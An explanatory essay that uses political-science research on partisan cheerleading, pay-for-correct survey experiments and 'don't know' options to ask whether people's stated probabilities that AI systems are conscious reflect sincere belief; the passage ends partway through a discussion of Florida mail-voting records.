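# Do People Mean What They Say About AI Consciousness? Sincere Belief and Identity Signaling in Surveys

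## What can a stated probability about AI consciousness mean?

AI consciousness is the possibility that an AI system has subjective experience, which philosophers describe as there being something it is like to be that system. A program might be highly capable and produce sentences about its feelings without feeling anything. Scientists and philosophers have no agreed test for AI consciousness. Survey researchers ask specialists and the public how likely they think it is, and readers tend to take the answers as a record of what those people believe. Political scientists have argued for years over whether answers to political questions should be read that way, and most of the tools for thinking about the AI case come from their work.

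A survey asks Ana, a hypothetical respondent, for the probability that any AI system in existence today is conscious, and she types 5%. She works among engineers who treat talk of conscious chatbots as a sign of gullibility, so a low number fits their views.

At face value, 5% is her credence, the probability she assigns to the claim that some current AI system is conscious. Someone with that credence finds the claim about as likely as drawing one particular ball from a bag of twenty. She would consider five cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true, provided someone could settle the question.

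She could have typed the same number for other reasons. Perhaps some unsettling conversations with a chatbot have led her to privately put the chance at 20%, but she types 5% because she thinks 20% would make her look gullible. Knowingly giving an answer one does not believe is called misreporting. Political scientists, who mostly study it among party supporters, also call it cheerleading.

Or perhaps she had no figure in mind until she read the question. She then recalled that chatbots work by predicting the next word and that their makers profit from hype. It did not occur to her that nobody can say which feature of a brain produces experience. She arrived at 5% and believed it as she typed it. This is congenial inference, in which people form a belief while answering, and the belief suits their group because the considerations that come to mind are one-sided.

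She may also have no view at all. In that case, she typed 5% because the form required a number and 5% seemed a modest way to say "probably not". Next month she would type 30% with as little hesitation. Her colleagues' opinions play no part here, unlike in congenial inference, where she also makes up her mind on the spot but leans in a predictable direction.

Expressive responding means giving survey answers that favor one's group more than one's underlying perceptions do. Those perceptions are the relevant experience and information a person has in memory. The term covers both misreporting and congenial inference.

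### What it takes to believe 5%

The definition of belief that best fits a stated probability comes from *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019), a review of research on why Democrats and Republicans answer factual questions differently. The review defines a belief as a probability distribution over a set of statements, exactly one of which is true. With only two statements (some current AI system is conscious, or none is), a single number describes the whole belief. In this usage, a person believes a statement when they give it more than half of the probability, and the more they give it, the more confident they are. So if Ana's 5% is sincere, she believes that no current system is conscious, and so does someone who sincerely says 45%, though with less confidence. A yes-or-no question would record the same answer for both, which is one good reason to ask for probabilities.

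This definition needs care in two respects when applied to AI. Bullock and Lenz restrict their review to factual questions, meaning questions about statements whose truth can be learned, because people's answers can then be compared with the correct ones. Whether a machine has experiences presumably has a true answer, so it seems sensible to give it a probability, but nobody can currently look that answer up to make the comparison. The stated probability also doesn't show how firmly a person holds it, since a philosopher who has worked on the problem for twenty years and a commuter who has considered it for five seconds can both say 5%.

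### How people arrive at an answer

The commuter's case is probably typical. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) gave reasons to doubt opinion researchers' long-held assumption that people already have opinions and surveys simply record them. When interviewers asked the same Americans the same political question twice, six months apart, only about half gave the same answer both times, and chance alone would have produced agreement in roughly 30% of cases.

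Their explanation relies on "considerations", meaning reasons for favoring one side of an issue over the other. They proposed that most people have considerations on both sides of most issues. When asked a question, people think of a few of these, more readily the ones they have used recently, and answer by averaging across them. One of their interviewees, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending because the schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools. On their account, different considerations came to mind in each interview, and the teacher need not have changed any opinion or noticed a conflict.

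A toy calculation shows how much movement this allows. Suppose Ana remembers ten considerations about AI consciousness, four in favor and six against, and three come to mind at random in each interview, with repeats allowed. In about 35% of interviews, most of what she thinks of will favor consciousness. Now suppose her colleagues' talk makes each consideration against twice as likely to come to mind as each one in favor. She then leans toward consciousness in only about 16% of interviews, though she has forgotten nothing and is trying to answer honestly. Her changing answers in the first case illustrate unsettled opinion, and the drop from 35% to 16% illustrates congenial inference.

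The evidence for the theory is good but not conclusive. In a 1987 survey, Zaller and Feldman had interviewers ask people what had gone through their minds as they answered, and the direction of those remarks correlated with the answers at about 0.7. They concede that this does not prove the thoughts caused the answers, since people might choose a side and then find reasons for it. Their questions also concerned public policy and did not ask for a percentage. Opinions about machine consciousness are probably less settled than opinions about government services, but that is an extrapolation.

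*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides the process more finely, into four stages: a respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, combines them into a judgment, and reports an answer. Reporting includes fitting the judgment to the available options and sometimes editing it to be consistent with earlier answers or to make a better impression. *The Psychology of Survey Response*, a later book by Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Rasinski, keeps the four stages and breaks them into smaller steps. Effortmark's *Book review* lists making an estimate from partial retrieval as one of these steps.

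Ana's number could have been affected at different stages. Misreporting happens at the end, when a person edits their answer, and it can be partial. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe the final answer as a possible compromise between a person's judgment and social pressure, so someone who privately believes 20% might report 12% as easily as 5%. Congenial inference happens earlier, during retrieval and judgment. Someone without a view may have trouble at the start, because "conscious" can mean awake, clever, or able to feel pain, and at the end, because they have no basis for deciding whether "very unlikely" means 1% or 10%.

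Earlier questions can strongly influence how people answer a question about something unfamiliar. Tourangeau and Rasinski report an experiment in which people were asked about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before Congress. After neutral questions, 12.5% favored it. Immediately after a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% did, and fewer said they did not know. Respondents apparently took it for an anti-inflation measure. In a replication with a different unfamiliar issue, wording that made the issue clear removed the effect. An AI survey risks the same effect if it leaves "conscious" undefined or asks about consciousness straight after several questions about chatbots as companions.

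### Can someone misreport a belief made up on the spot?

If people assemble their answers as they go, it is unclear what it would mean to believe one thing and say another. *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman's critical review of the research on party supporters, defines insincerity as misrepresenting a private psychological state, including the awareness that one does not know. By this definition, Ana can be insincere without privately believing the probability is 20%. If she knows she has no idea and types 5% to side with her colleagues, she has misreported her ignorance.

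In their supplement, Malka and Adelman classify respondents by what they are trying to do. They count people as sincere if they answer in good faith from a one-sided set of considerations they have absorbed, but not if they search memory for whatever supports their side and stop as soon as they find something. They call this kind of search congenial inference and count it as a form of misrepresentation. Bullock and Lenz use the term for biased recall and for rules of thumb that favor one's party. For stated credences, the most useful distinction is whether Ana believes the number when she gives it. Her answer is congenial inference if she does, however lopsided her search was, and misreporting if she knows that she does not. The distinction will be blurry in practice, since people do not always know why they stopped thinking.

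*How We Do Things with Surveys* (2025) raises a more radical objection. It treats an answer as a speech act, and reporting a belief is only one kind of speech act. A respondent with no belief has nothing to report truly or falsely, but may still want to get something across. In one of the paper's examples, a citizen crashes while rushing to the polls and later tells a survey that she voted. Her answer is false, but it may be the best way she has to say what sort of citizen she is. Ana's 5% could similarly mean "I am not the kind of person who falls for chatbots" or "do not give these things rights". She would then be answering a question nobody had asked her, without feeling that she was lying. This seems right as a description of some respondents, but anyone who wants to know credences still has a problem, because these answers do not report them.

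### Sincere, accurate, and shaped by identity

Much confusion about survey answers comes from conflating three questions: whether an answer matches what the person thinks (sincerity), whether it matches the facts (accuracy), and whether her identity influenced how she came to give it. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other two.

A sincere answer can be badly wrong. Bullock and Lenz give the example of someone who believes American unemployment was 20% in January 2017, when it was 4.8%. Someone can also answer insincerely and be right by luck, if she repeats her side's claim while doubting it and the claim happens to be true. And an answer that suits the respondent's side can be both sincere and correct. Unemployment did fall under President Obama, so a Democrat who says it fell may be moved by loyalty or by knowledge, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

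Malka and Adelman note that someone may be drawn to a conclusion because it fits their identity and still endorse it sincerely. Group membership can also lead people to different answers when they are all trying to be right. Bullock and Lenz imagine people who must say how inflation changed under President Reagan and can recall only that he was a Republican. Republicans think Republican presidents usually do well, so they guess that inflation fell, and Democrats guess the reverse. An engineer who concludes that AI systems aren't conscious because her colleagues understand them and say that nothing is going on inside is reasoning in much the same way, which is not foolish.

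Asking people how sure they are does not show whether they are sincere. Malka and Adelman point out that people who answer hesitantly may be making an honest guess or defaulting to their own side out of loyalty, while those who answer confidently may be expressing conviction or enthusiastically cheering for their side. An extreme probability, such as 0%, could also reflect either conviction or cheering.

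We can't check the accuracy of a stated probability that an AI is conscious. Even the discovery of a conscious machine would not refute a credence of 5%, since claims given a 5% probability should turn out true one time in twenty. Researchers can still investigate whether the number is sincere and where it came from.

### Why the difference matters for averages and policy

Suppose a legislature will fund research on AI welfare once the public's average estimate of the probability that some current AI system is conscious reaches 10%. A survey finds that engineers average 4% and everyone else averages 12%. If the two groups are equally large in the sample, the overall average is 8%, and the legislature doesn't fund the research.

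Those figures fit two situations. In the first, the engineers privately think 12% as well but give a lower number. The true average is then 12%, the identity gap (the difference between the two groups' average answers) is an artifact of the survey, and a method that got people to answer candidly would reverse the decision. In the second, the engineers really do think 4%, so such a method would change nothing, and 8% correctly reports the average belief. *Measurement* makes the general point about age differences in self-reports, warning that an observed gap may be a true difference, a difference in how people go about answering, or an unknown mixture of the two.

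Sincere numbers can still mislead if the legislature wants them as evidence about machines rather than about people. A thousand engineers who all rely on the same two arguments provide little more evidence than one engineer who has thought of both. The legislature could correct for this by finding out what they would say after taking into account considerations they had missed, or by giving their agreement less weight, but not by encouraging them to be honest.

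Numbers from people without a view need a different interpretation. If their guesses scatter at random, a large sample reduces the noise in the average, but the average may still reflect the response scale more than anyone's opinion. If the same cue shifts all their answers, as the inflation questions shifted answers about the Monetary Control Bill, a larger sample only measures the questionnaire's effect more precisely.

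Misreported probabilities are poor evidence of what people believe, but they may still help predict what people do. Malka and Adelman argue that people who insincerely repeat their party's claims will mostly act on the party loyalty that led them to repeat those claims. Similarly, an engineer who thinks the probability of AI consciousness is 20% but reports 5% might well vote with people who believe it is 5%. Her reported answer could then predict her vote better than her actual belief would, even though it understates that belief by a factor of four. Researchers cannot tell from a single survey whether the answers are sincere. They have to compare answers given under different conditions, and in political surveys the condition they have changed most often is whether respondents earn money for correct answers.

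## What happens when partisans are paid for correct answers?

In pay-for-correct experiments, researchers randomly choose some respondents and pay them for answers that match a known truth, while everyone else answers as usual. A Democrat who suspects that things went well under a Republican president loses nothing by saying otherwise in an ordinary survey, but in the paid group she would expect to miss out on the payment. If the parties differ less in the paid group, part of the usual gap probably comes from something other than settled differences in belief.

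The more people value money relative to the pleasure of supporting their side, the more payment should shrink the gap between partisans' answers. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2013) presents a simple model of this trade-off and two experiments based on it.

### When money changes an answer

One of their questions was whether fewer or more American soldiers died in Iraq in the first half of 2008 than in the second half of 2007. "More" reflected badly on a Republican president, so it suited Democrats. The correct answer was "fewer". (Respondents could also say "about the same", which the model leaves out.)

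Suppose Dana, a Democrat, has to choose. In the model, the value of an answer to her is

(1 + I)p + c·e

Here p is the chance she gives the answer of being correct, and I is the payment for a correct answer. Her taste for cheering is c, and e is 1 for her party's answer and 0 for the other one. The 1 in the brackets is the satisfaction of telling the truth, and I and c are measured in units of it. If I = 1, the payment is worth as much to her as the satisfaction of giving an answer she is certain is true.

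From here on, let p be the chance she gives to her party's answer. That answer is worth (1 + I)p + c to her, and the other is worth (1 + I)(1 − p). She gives the party's answer when the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p)

Suppose Dana thinks there is a 30% chance that "more" is correct, and her taste for cheering is 0.6. Without payment, the threshold is 0.4, so she says "more" even though she thinks it is probably wrong, because "more" is worth 0.9 to her and "fewer" is worth 0.7. When I = 1, the threshold doubles to 0.8 and she switches to "fewer" without changing her belief about Iraq, because "fewer" is now worth 1.4 and "more" is worth 1.2.

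Now suppose Dana has no idea which answer is right, so p = 0.5. The threshold is then zero whatever the payment, because both answers are equally likely to earn the money and she may as well give the one she enjoys. If p is just below 0.5, only a very large payment changes her answer. With the same taste for cheering, she switches once I exceeds 0.5 if p is 0.3, but I must exceed 5 if p is 0.45 and 29 if p is 0.49. If p is above 0.5, payment changes nothing, because the party's answer is already her best guess.

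The same reasoning applies to Republicans in reverse. A Democrat and a Republican who agree completely about the evidence can therefore give opposite answers. This happens most easily when both put the probability at 0.5, because even a slight taste for cheering then separates them. A gap that remains when partisans are paid could reflect different beliefs, but it could also arise because they enjoy cheering more than they want the money, or are too unsure for the money to matter.

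Uncertainty is probably the most important of these for AI consciousness. Many people asked about it presumably have little idea of the answer, and in this model they are the most free to follow their group. Even if someone could pay them for being right, the money would barely change their answers.

### Paying people to admit ignorance

Bullock and colleagues deal with the unsure by adding a "don't know" option. They assume that choosing it gives Dana a fixed psychological benefit V plus whatever payment D comes with it. This total doesn't depend on what she believes or how much she likes to cheer. She prefers "don't know" to the other party's answer when V + D is greater than (1 + I)(1 − p), that is, when

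p > 1 − (V + D)/(1 + I)

And she prefers it to her own party's answer when V + D is greater than (1 + I)p + c, that is, when

c < V + D − (1 + I)p

The working paper gives a different formula for this last boundary, c = (V + D)/((1 + I)p), which does not follow from the values it assigns to the answers. The paper's own example shows the error. With I = 1, D = 0.75 and V = 0.5, Dana is indifferent between "don't know" and the other party's answer at p = 0.375. If c = 0.5 at that p, she is also indifferent between the two parties' answers, so all three options should be worth the same to her. The subtraction gives 0.5 for the boundary, whereas the printed formula gives about 1.67. The error matters little, because the boundary slopes downward under both formulas and the experimental results don't depend on the formula.

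In the same illustration, a Democrat with p = 0.5 and a mild taste for cheering, say 0.2, gives the party's answer however much a correct answer pays. But if "don't know" also pays, she chooses it, because it is worth 1.25 to her and the party's answer is worth 1.2. With a taste of 0.6, she would still give the party's answer. So paying for "don't know" should detect people who are unsure and not especially keen to cheer, whose answers don't change when only correct answers earn money.

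### A lottery for correct answers

In October 2008, Bullock and colleagues put their questions to 626 people in the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an internet survey whose sample was designed to resemble the American adult population. For about half, chosen at random, each correct answer earned an entry in a drawing for a $200 gift certificate. Everyone had 20 seconds per question, and there was no "don't know" option. The analysis covers the 419 respondents who called themselves Democrats or Republicans.

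The prize was small. If answering everything correctly doubled the average 1-in-100 chance of winning, each correct answer was worth about 17 cents.

Bullock and colleagues placed every answer on a scale from 0 (most favorable to Republicans) to 1 (most favorable to Democrats) and compared the parties' averages. Eight of the ten political questions showed a clear gap in the unpaid group. Across those eight, the gap averaged 11.8% of the scale without payment and 5.3% with it, a fall of 55%. The gap without payment was fairly typical, since Bullock and Lenz cite an analysis that found an average gap of 15% on factual questions about recent conditions in the American National Election Studies from 1988 to 2008.

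The fall was uneven across questions. The gap fell from 9.2% to roughly nothing on President Bush's approval rating, but only from 20.1% to 17.5% on inflation under Bush. With about 400 answers to each question, most of these differences could be due to chance. The 55% is also probably a little too high, because the eight questions were selected by their gaps in the unpaid group, and some of those gaps will have been large by luck. Cheating is a less likely explanation, since answers to two obscure questions, on the price of gold in 1980 and the year of Bangladesh's independence, showed no sign that the paid group was looking things up.

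Payment also weakened the connection between people's factual answers and their votes. A shift of one standard deviation toward the Democratic answers was associated with a 22-point higher chance of intending to vote for Obama in the unpaid group, but only a 13-point higher chance in the paid group. The unpaid answers apparently predicted votes well partly because they reflected party loyalty.

### Adding a reward for "don't know"

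Bullock and colleagues recruited people for the 2012 experiment through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks whose users are not a representative sample. A control group of 156 received a flat 50 cents. Another 534 people received a randomly assigned amount, between 10 cents and a dollar, for each correct answer. The remaining 660 got the same offer but could also answer "don't know" for 20%, 25% or 33% of the payment for a correct answer. The analysis again covers only the 795 Democrats and Republicans.

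Participants answered each question by moving an arrow along a line. For a question about how much unemployment had changed under Bush, the line ran from a 2-point fall to a 4-point rise. A bar beneath the arrow covered a fifth of the line, and an answer was correct if the bar covered the true figure. Everyone answered five questions before hearing about any bonus, then answered two new questions and the same five again.

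On the ten questions that had shown party differences before the bonuses, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 14.5% of the scale in the control group, 5.8% when participants were paid for correct answers, and 2.8% when they were also paid for answering "don't know." On the question about unemployment under Bush, these gaps correspond to about 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points.

Larger payments did not reliably reduce the partisan gap more. Ten cents per correct answer reduced it by 56% and a dollar by 80%, but 75 cents reduced it by only about 42%. If people differ in how much they enjoy cheering for their party, the reduction should grow with the payment, but the samples were too small to show whether it does.

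When people could earn money by answering "don't know", they did so 47.8% of the time. That answer paid 20% of the prize for a correct one, so someone who cares only about money should choose it only if she thinks the bar has less than a 20% chance of covering the truth. Since the bar covers 20% of the line, placing it at random would pay as well on average. Bullock and colleagues infer that the people who answered "don't know" were aware that they did not know, and that such people account for at least half of the partisan gap that remains when people are paid for correct answers.

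This inference depends on how they scored "don't know". They gave it the same neutral score for both parties, so each "don't know" automatically shrinks the measured gap. Paying for correct answers alone had left a gap of 5.8%. If 47.8% of answers are neutral and the rest keep that gap, the overall gap should be about 3.0%, close to the 2.8% they measured. Those who still gave an answer were therefore about as divided as before, and nearly all of the further drop came from people who chose "don't know".

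Before hearing about the bonuses, the people who later chose "don't know" had been as divided by party as everyone else. So many partisan answers came from people who would withdraw them for a few cents. But someone can withdraw an answer and still sincerely lean toward it. A Democrat might be sure that unemployment rose under Bush but have no idea whether it rose by one point or four. She could easily prefer a certain 5 cents to a doubtful 25, and taking it would not mean that her earlier answer was cheering. Some people also prefer a sure payment to a gamble.

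Paying partisans for correct answers brought Democrats' and Republicans' answers closer together but no closer to the truth. The average answer was 28% of the scale away from the truth in both the control group and the group paid for correct answers. If unpaid partisans had been hiding what they knew, payment should have made their answers more accurate. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the parties may share mistaken beliefs, or that people's beliefs are so weak that they are mostly guessing. Guessing seems the more likely explanation for most people, given how many chose "don't know".

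Their design also cannot separate the effect of paying for "don't know" from the effect of offering it, because everyone who could choose it was paid for doing so. In *A Measurement Gap?*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2023) offered it without payment. Their 2017 experiment on Mechanical Turk asked nine questions on politically charged subjects such as Obama's birthplace and the causes of global warming. With question formats common in commercial polls, people were 35 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the truth suited their party. The gap fell to about 21 points when the survey included a "don't know" option and a reassurance that it was fine not to know, and left out remarks such as "some people believe" that lent support to the false answer. Leaving out those remarks alone had not reduced the gap, so the option and the reassurance probably accounted for most of the reduction.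 Offering "don't know" without payment may therefore achieve much of what Bullock and colleagues achieved by paying for it.

### Larger payments and a simple request

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, found a similar effect using randomly recruited national samples and larger payments. Respondents in both studies answered five questions about economic conditions, including the unemployment rate and the size of the federal debt. In autumn 2004, some of the 618 respondents could earn $1 for each correct answer. In spring 2008, a third of the 1,511 respondents could earn $2, and another third received only an on-screen request to be accurate.

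Prior and colleagues counted errors instead of comparing the parties' average answers. A congenial error is one that makes the respondent's own party look good. Bush was president in both years, so putting unemployment too low was a congenial error for a Republican and an uncongenial one for a Democrat. They measured partisan bias as the percentage of answers that were congenial errors minus the percentage that were uncongenial errors, leaving out respondents who favored neither party.

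On questions that did not mention Bush, 39.6% of unpaid respondents' answers were congenial errors and 28.1% were uncongenial errors, a bias of 11.5 points. Payment reduced the bias to 6.1 points and raised the share of correct answers from 32.3% to 36.5%. The evidence is reasonably good when the studies are pooled but weaker when they are taken separately. In 2008, payment reduced the bias by 6.1 points with a standard error of 3.8, which is statistically significant only because Prior and colleagues tested for a change in one direction.

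Prior and colleagues' request told respondents that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important to the research. It reduced bias about as much as paying $2 per correct answer. Bias in the 2008 study was 9.9 points without either, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the request. The request barely changed the share of correct answers, from 33.2% to 33.5%, because people made fewer errors in their own party's favor but more in the other's. Prior and colleagues think that some respondents noticed their own bias and overcorrected.

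They recommend such requests to other researchers because the requests are free and don't require anyone to decide which answers are correct. That would make them attractive for questions about AI consciousness, which have no answer key (though some scoring methods try to reward honesty without one). However, the request in the experiment did rely on an answer key, because it included a promise to tell respondents how many questions they had answered correctly. That promise may have made them careful. Researchers could ask for careful answers about AI consciousness, but they couldn't promise to tell respondents how many they got right.

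### Party cues and political knowledge

For a random half of the 2008 respondents, the questions mentioned President Bush. Bias appeared to be somewhat larger in this half, and the combined effect of payment and the request was about half as large and no longer distinguishable from zero. This doesn't show that payment stops working once a question mentions a president, because the difference between the effects with and without the mention could easily be chance (one-tailed p = 0.23). Several of the questions used by Bullock and colleagues also named a president, and payment still shrank the gap on them. On unemployment under Obama, the gap fell from 29.3% of the scale to 8.3%.

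Prior and colleagues also compared people by their score on a separate test of political knowledge. Payment and the request had no effect on people with low scores. In the control group, people who knew more about politics gave more biased answers, but this pattern disappeared among people given a reason to be accurate.

The model's threshold helps explain this. Someone who follows politics closely may be fairly sure that her party's answer is wrong, so she loses money by cheering, while someone who knows little is near p = 0.5 and loses little or nothing. Prior and colleagues also told everyone in the 2004 study that many people do not know the answers, and encouraged them to guess anyway. They suspect that paying for "don't know" would have reduced the bias of the less knowledgeable too.

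### What the researchers concluded

Bullock and colleagues concluded in their working paper that differences in factual beliefs between the parties may be "more illusory than real". They regard their estimates as a minimum because small payments cannot sway the people most eager to cheer for their party. Others dispute whether a smaller gap under payment shows that the unpaid answers were insincere. Matthew Graham's pooled estimate from 44 studies is lower, with cheerleading accounting for about a quarter of the bias, according to the summary *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*.

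The journal version of *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) keeps this conclusion and gives more prominence to another, that Americans know little about politics but often recognize that they don't know. The main figures appear not to have changed during peer review. Bullock and Lenz's account of the published article gives the same partisan gaps among unpaid respondents as the working paper, 12% and 15%, and the same lottery value of about 17 cents per correct answer.

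Prior and colleagues changed their claim a little more. In a draft, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2013) proposed that partisans give wrong answers even though they have, or could infer, more accurate information. In the published version, the claim is that partisans give answers that suit their party even though they have, or could infer, information that is less flattering to it. The later wording fits the results better, since the request for accuracy made answers less partisan but not noticeably more correct.

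They also allow for both misreporting and congenial inference. The model assumes that Dana's p stays fixed, so payment can only change what she reports. But if payment makes her think longer, p itself may change, and her unpaid answer may have been what she believed when she gave it. The gap shrinks in both cases, so its size alone cannot show whether payment stopped her from misreporting or led her to change her mind.

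## Does a smaller gap show that people were insincere?

Payment might change Dana's answer about Iraq by stopping her from misreporting or by making her think again. It might also lead her to look up the figure online, pick the answer she expects the researchers to favor, or choose "don't know" if the survey offers it. Any of these changes can shrink the gap between the parties, but only misreporting involves insincerity.

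Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University, has probably done the most to distinguish between these explanations. In 2026 he published a reanalysis of 44 American studies, in which he worked out what each technique can and can't establish.

### Explanations that don't involve insincerity

Looking up answers is a fairly small worry. Suppose the average Democrat answers a question at 50% of the scale, the average Republican answers at 70%, and the truth is 10%. If a tenth of each party looks up the answer, the Republican average falls by 6 points and the Democratic average by 4, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18. As long as the people who cheat are about as divided as everyone else, the share of the gap that closes equals the share of people who cheat. Payment would have to lead a third of respondents to cheat to close a third of the gap this way. The danger is greater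 in a study of one party, where there is no shift in the other party to offset the 6 points. Researchers can avoid most of the problem by paying for predictions, since nobody can look up a statistic that the government hasn't published yet.

It is harder to rule out that respondents paid for correct answers give the ones they think the researchers believe. Malka and Adelman take this objection from the political scientist Adam Berinsky, and they report Bullock and Lenz's reply that it is unlikely to explain the results when a survey has equal numbers of questions favoring each party. That reply seems incomplete, because Republicans who assume that professors prefer Democratic answers will move toward the Democrats on every question, however well the questions are balanced. Graham's remedy is to name the source that determines the correct answer, for example by asking for the official unemployment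 rate as the Bureau of Labor Statistics defines it. He notes that researchers tend not to pay for answers about political rumors, where respondents and researchers may trust different sources. No source can determine the correct answer about AI consciousness, so a respondent offered money for the "correct" probability could only guess the opinion of whoever was paying.

Scoring "don't know" as neutral is especially misleading when researchers do it only for the paid group. Malka and Adelman found a case of this in a follow-up by Bullock and colleagues that asked one question about unemployment during Obama's first term. The gap was 36.6% of the scale among unpaid respondents and 14.4% among those who could earn money for a correct answer or for "don't know". But the unpaid figure excluded people who said "don't know", while the paid figure counted them as exactly between the parties. If half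 of each group had said "don't know" and the rest had given the same answers in both groups, the recorded gap would still have fallen from 36.6% to 18.3%. Scoring both groups the same way removes this error.

The most serious alternative to misreporting is that payment makes people think more carefully. One way to separate the two explanations is to mention the payment only after respondents have read the question, as Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood did in 2018. By then people have had a chance to form a one-sided belief, and the payment mainly discourages them from misstating it. Graham points out that this works only once, because respondents expect payment from the second question onward. Even on the first question, respondents may think again when they hear about the money.

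Khanna and Sood found that payment had modest effects. They asked people to interpret figures on whether a policy had worked. According to Malka and Adelman, when the figures contradicted people's views, payment raised the share who read them correctly by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and only three of the six increases were statistically significant.

Another approach is to observe how people arrive at their answers. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, let respondents search for information before each answer. The questions covered matters on which the parties openly disagree, such as whether scientists agree that humans are warming the planet and whether millions of people voted illegally in 2016. If payment made people reason more fairly, we might expect them to choose less partisan sources. Payment reduced the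 gap in answers by about a third on average, but the parties' supporters differed as much as before in the sources they chose.

Graham sees this as evidence for misreporting. The evidence is good but not decisive, since someone can read the same partisan article and weigh it more carefully, or recall things she already knew. About two-thirds of the gap also remained. According to PsyPost, the results suggest that answers to such questions are mostly accurate measures of genuine beliefs, although Peterson allows that divisions might shrink further on topics where being wrong has more serious consequences.

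### What 44 studies show together

Graham and his research assistants obtained the original data behind 25 articles and preprints, covering about 250,000 answers from 71,000 people. They scored all the answers in the same way, estimated the effect of each treatment separately, and averaged the estimates. The treatments were researchers' attempts to make answers less partisan, most often by paying for correct answers.

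Without any treatment, Democrats and Republicans differed by about 19% of the scale. Treatment reduced the gap to about 14%, a drop of roughly 5 points, or a quarter. The 23 treatments that paid people for correct answers reduced the gap by about 6 points, or a third, while requests for honesty and some other methods reduced it considerably less.

These averages cover a wide range of results. Graham estimates that the true effect varies between studies with a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, most lie between an 11-point fall in the gap and a 1-point rise. So the average is a poor guide to any particular topic, and it would be a mistake to subtract a quarter from the gap between two groups in a survey about AI.

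The insincere share of partisan disagreement may be more than a quarter, because a small payment won't stop everyone from cheering, or less, because the figure includes people who thought harder and changed their minds. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

Across 242 questions, the average Democratic and Republican answers also had a correlation of 0.81 before researchers tried to make people answer more honestly, and 0.86 after. Researchers had chosen many of these questions because they suspected partisan bias, so the parties probably agree even more on ordinary factual questions. Graham concludes that expressive responding is a modest part of partisan bias, and that partisan bias is a modest part of what people believe.

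### Attachment to a party made little difference

Both misreporting and congenial inference should be more common among people who are strongly attached to a party, since they presumably enjoy cheering for their side more and have more reason to want it to be right. Graham didn't find this pattern. Treatment reduced the gap by 17% among people who only lean toward a party, 27% among weak partisans and 21% among strong partisans. In points, the reduction rose slightly with attachment, from about 3 to 5, but the difference could easily be chance.

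The gap fell slightly more among people who had not gone beyond high school (5.8 points) than among those with graduate degrees (4.4 points). If insincerity explained the drop, it should also have been larger among the more educated, because respondents have to know which answer helps their side before they can favor it.

Some individual studies did find the expected pattern. Prior and colleagues found that payment affected people who knew a lot about politics but not those who knew little. Malka and Adelman rely on such findings to argue that expressive responders are those most devoted to their party. Graham's estimates, which draw on far more people, weaken that argument but don't refute it, because education is only a rough substitute for political knowledge. For surveys on AI consciousness, his results are a reason not to assume that the most committed members of a camp give the least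 sincere answers.

Researchers disagree about whether larger payments reduce the gap more. Malka and Adelman say that they generally did in Bullock and colleagues' experiment. Graham finds no convincing evidence of this in either of the two experiments that varied the amount. His reading fits the numbers better. In Bullock and colleagues' data, 75 cents reduced the gap less than 10 cents did. In the other experiment, by Peterson and Iyengar, 25 cents per correct answer reduced the average gap on topics such as immigrant crime and voter fraud by 9 percentage points, while a dollar reduced it by 6.

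If further experiments with larger samples also show no increase, contrary to the model of Dana's choice, the offer of payment may work mainly because people take it as a sign that accuracy matters here. The offer would then be closer to asking for accuracy than paying for it, and researchers would learn less from its effect about what people had been hiding.

### Cases where respondents knew the answer

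The best evidence of misreporting comes from questions that people could hardly get wrong by accident. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, his press secretary claimed that it had drawn the largest audience ever, although photographs showed a much bigger crowd at Obama's in 2009. For *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, Schaffner and Luks (2017) surveyed 1,388 American adults over the next two days. They showed half of them unlabeled photographs of the two crowds and asked which photograph had more people.

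Fifteen percent of Trump voters chose the photograph with the visibly smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of people who hadn't voted. The error rates in the other two groups show roughly how many people click carelessly or misread the question. After subtracting those errors, about 12% or 13% of Trump voters apparently gave an answer they could see was wrong. A later study replicated the difference between Republicans and Democrats, according to PsyPost.

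Schaffner and Luks asked the other half of their sample which photograph came from which inauguration, and 41% of Trump voters were wrong, compared with 8% of Clinton voters and 21% of nonvoters. Some of these Trump voters may have knowingly given the wrong answer to show support, but many had probably never seen the photographs and sincerely guessed that a man they admired had drawn the bigger crowd. The partisan gap grew from about 13 points to 33 once people could be honestly unsure of the answer. A survey that asked only this question could not have shown how much of the gap was misreporting.

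The crowd question probably underestimates people's willingness to misreport, since it takes more nerve to contradict a photograph than to slightly misstate an opinion. But Malka and Adelman are right that 85% of Trump voters gave the answer that matched the photograph, even though it was uncomfortable for them. They also note that the gap between Trump and Clinton voters was 25 percentage points among people with a college education and 9 among those without, a pattern Graham did not find across all the studies.

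Voting records provide a similar check on what people say about themselves. In July 2020, Trump was attacking voting by mail as an invitation to fraud. Smith, Shino and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Elite Cue-Taking*, asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted and compared more than 11,000 replies with the state's records. About 4,100 of the respondents had voted by mail in the previous two general elections. Many of the Trump supporters among them said they usually voted in person, including an estimated 31% of Republican Trump supporters who weren't worried about catching COVID-19.

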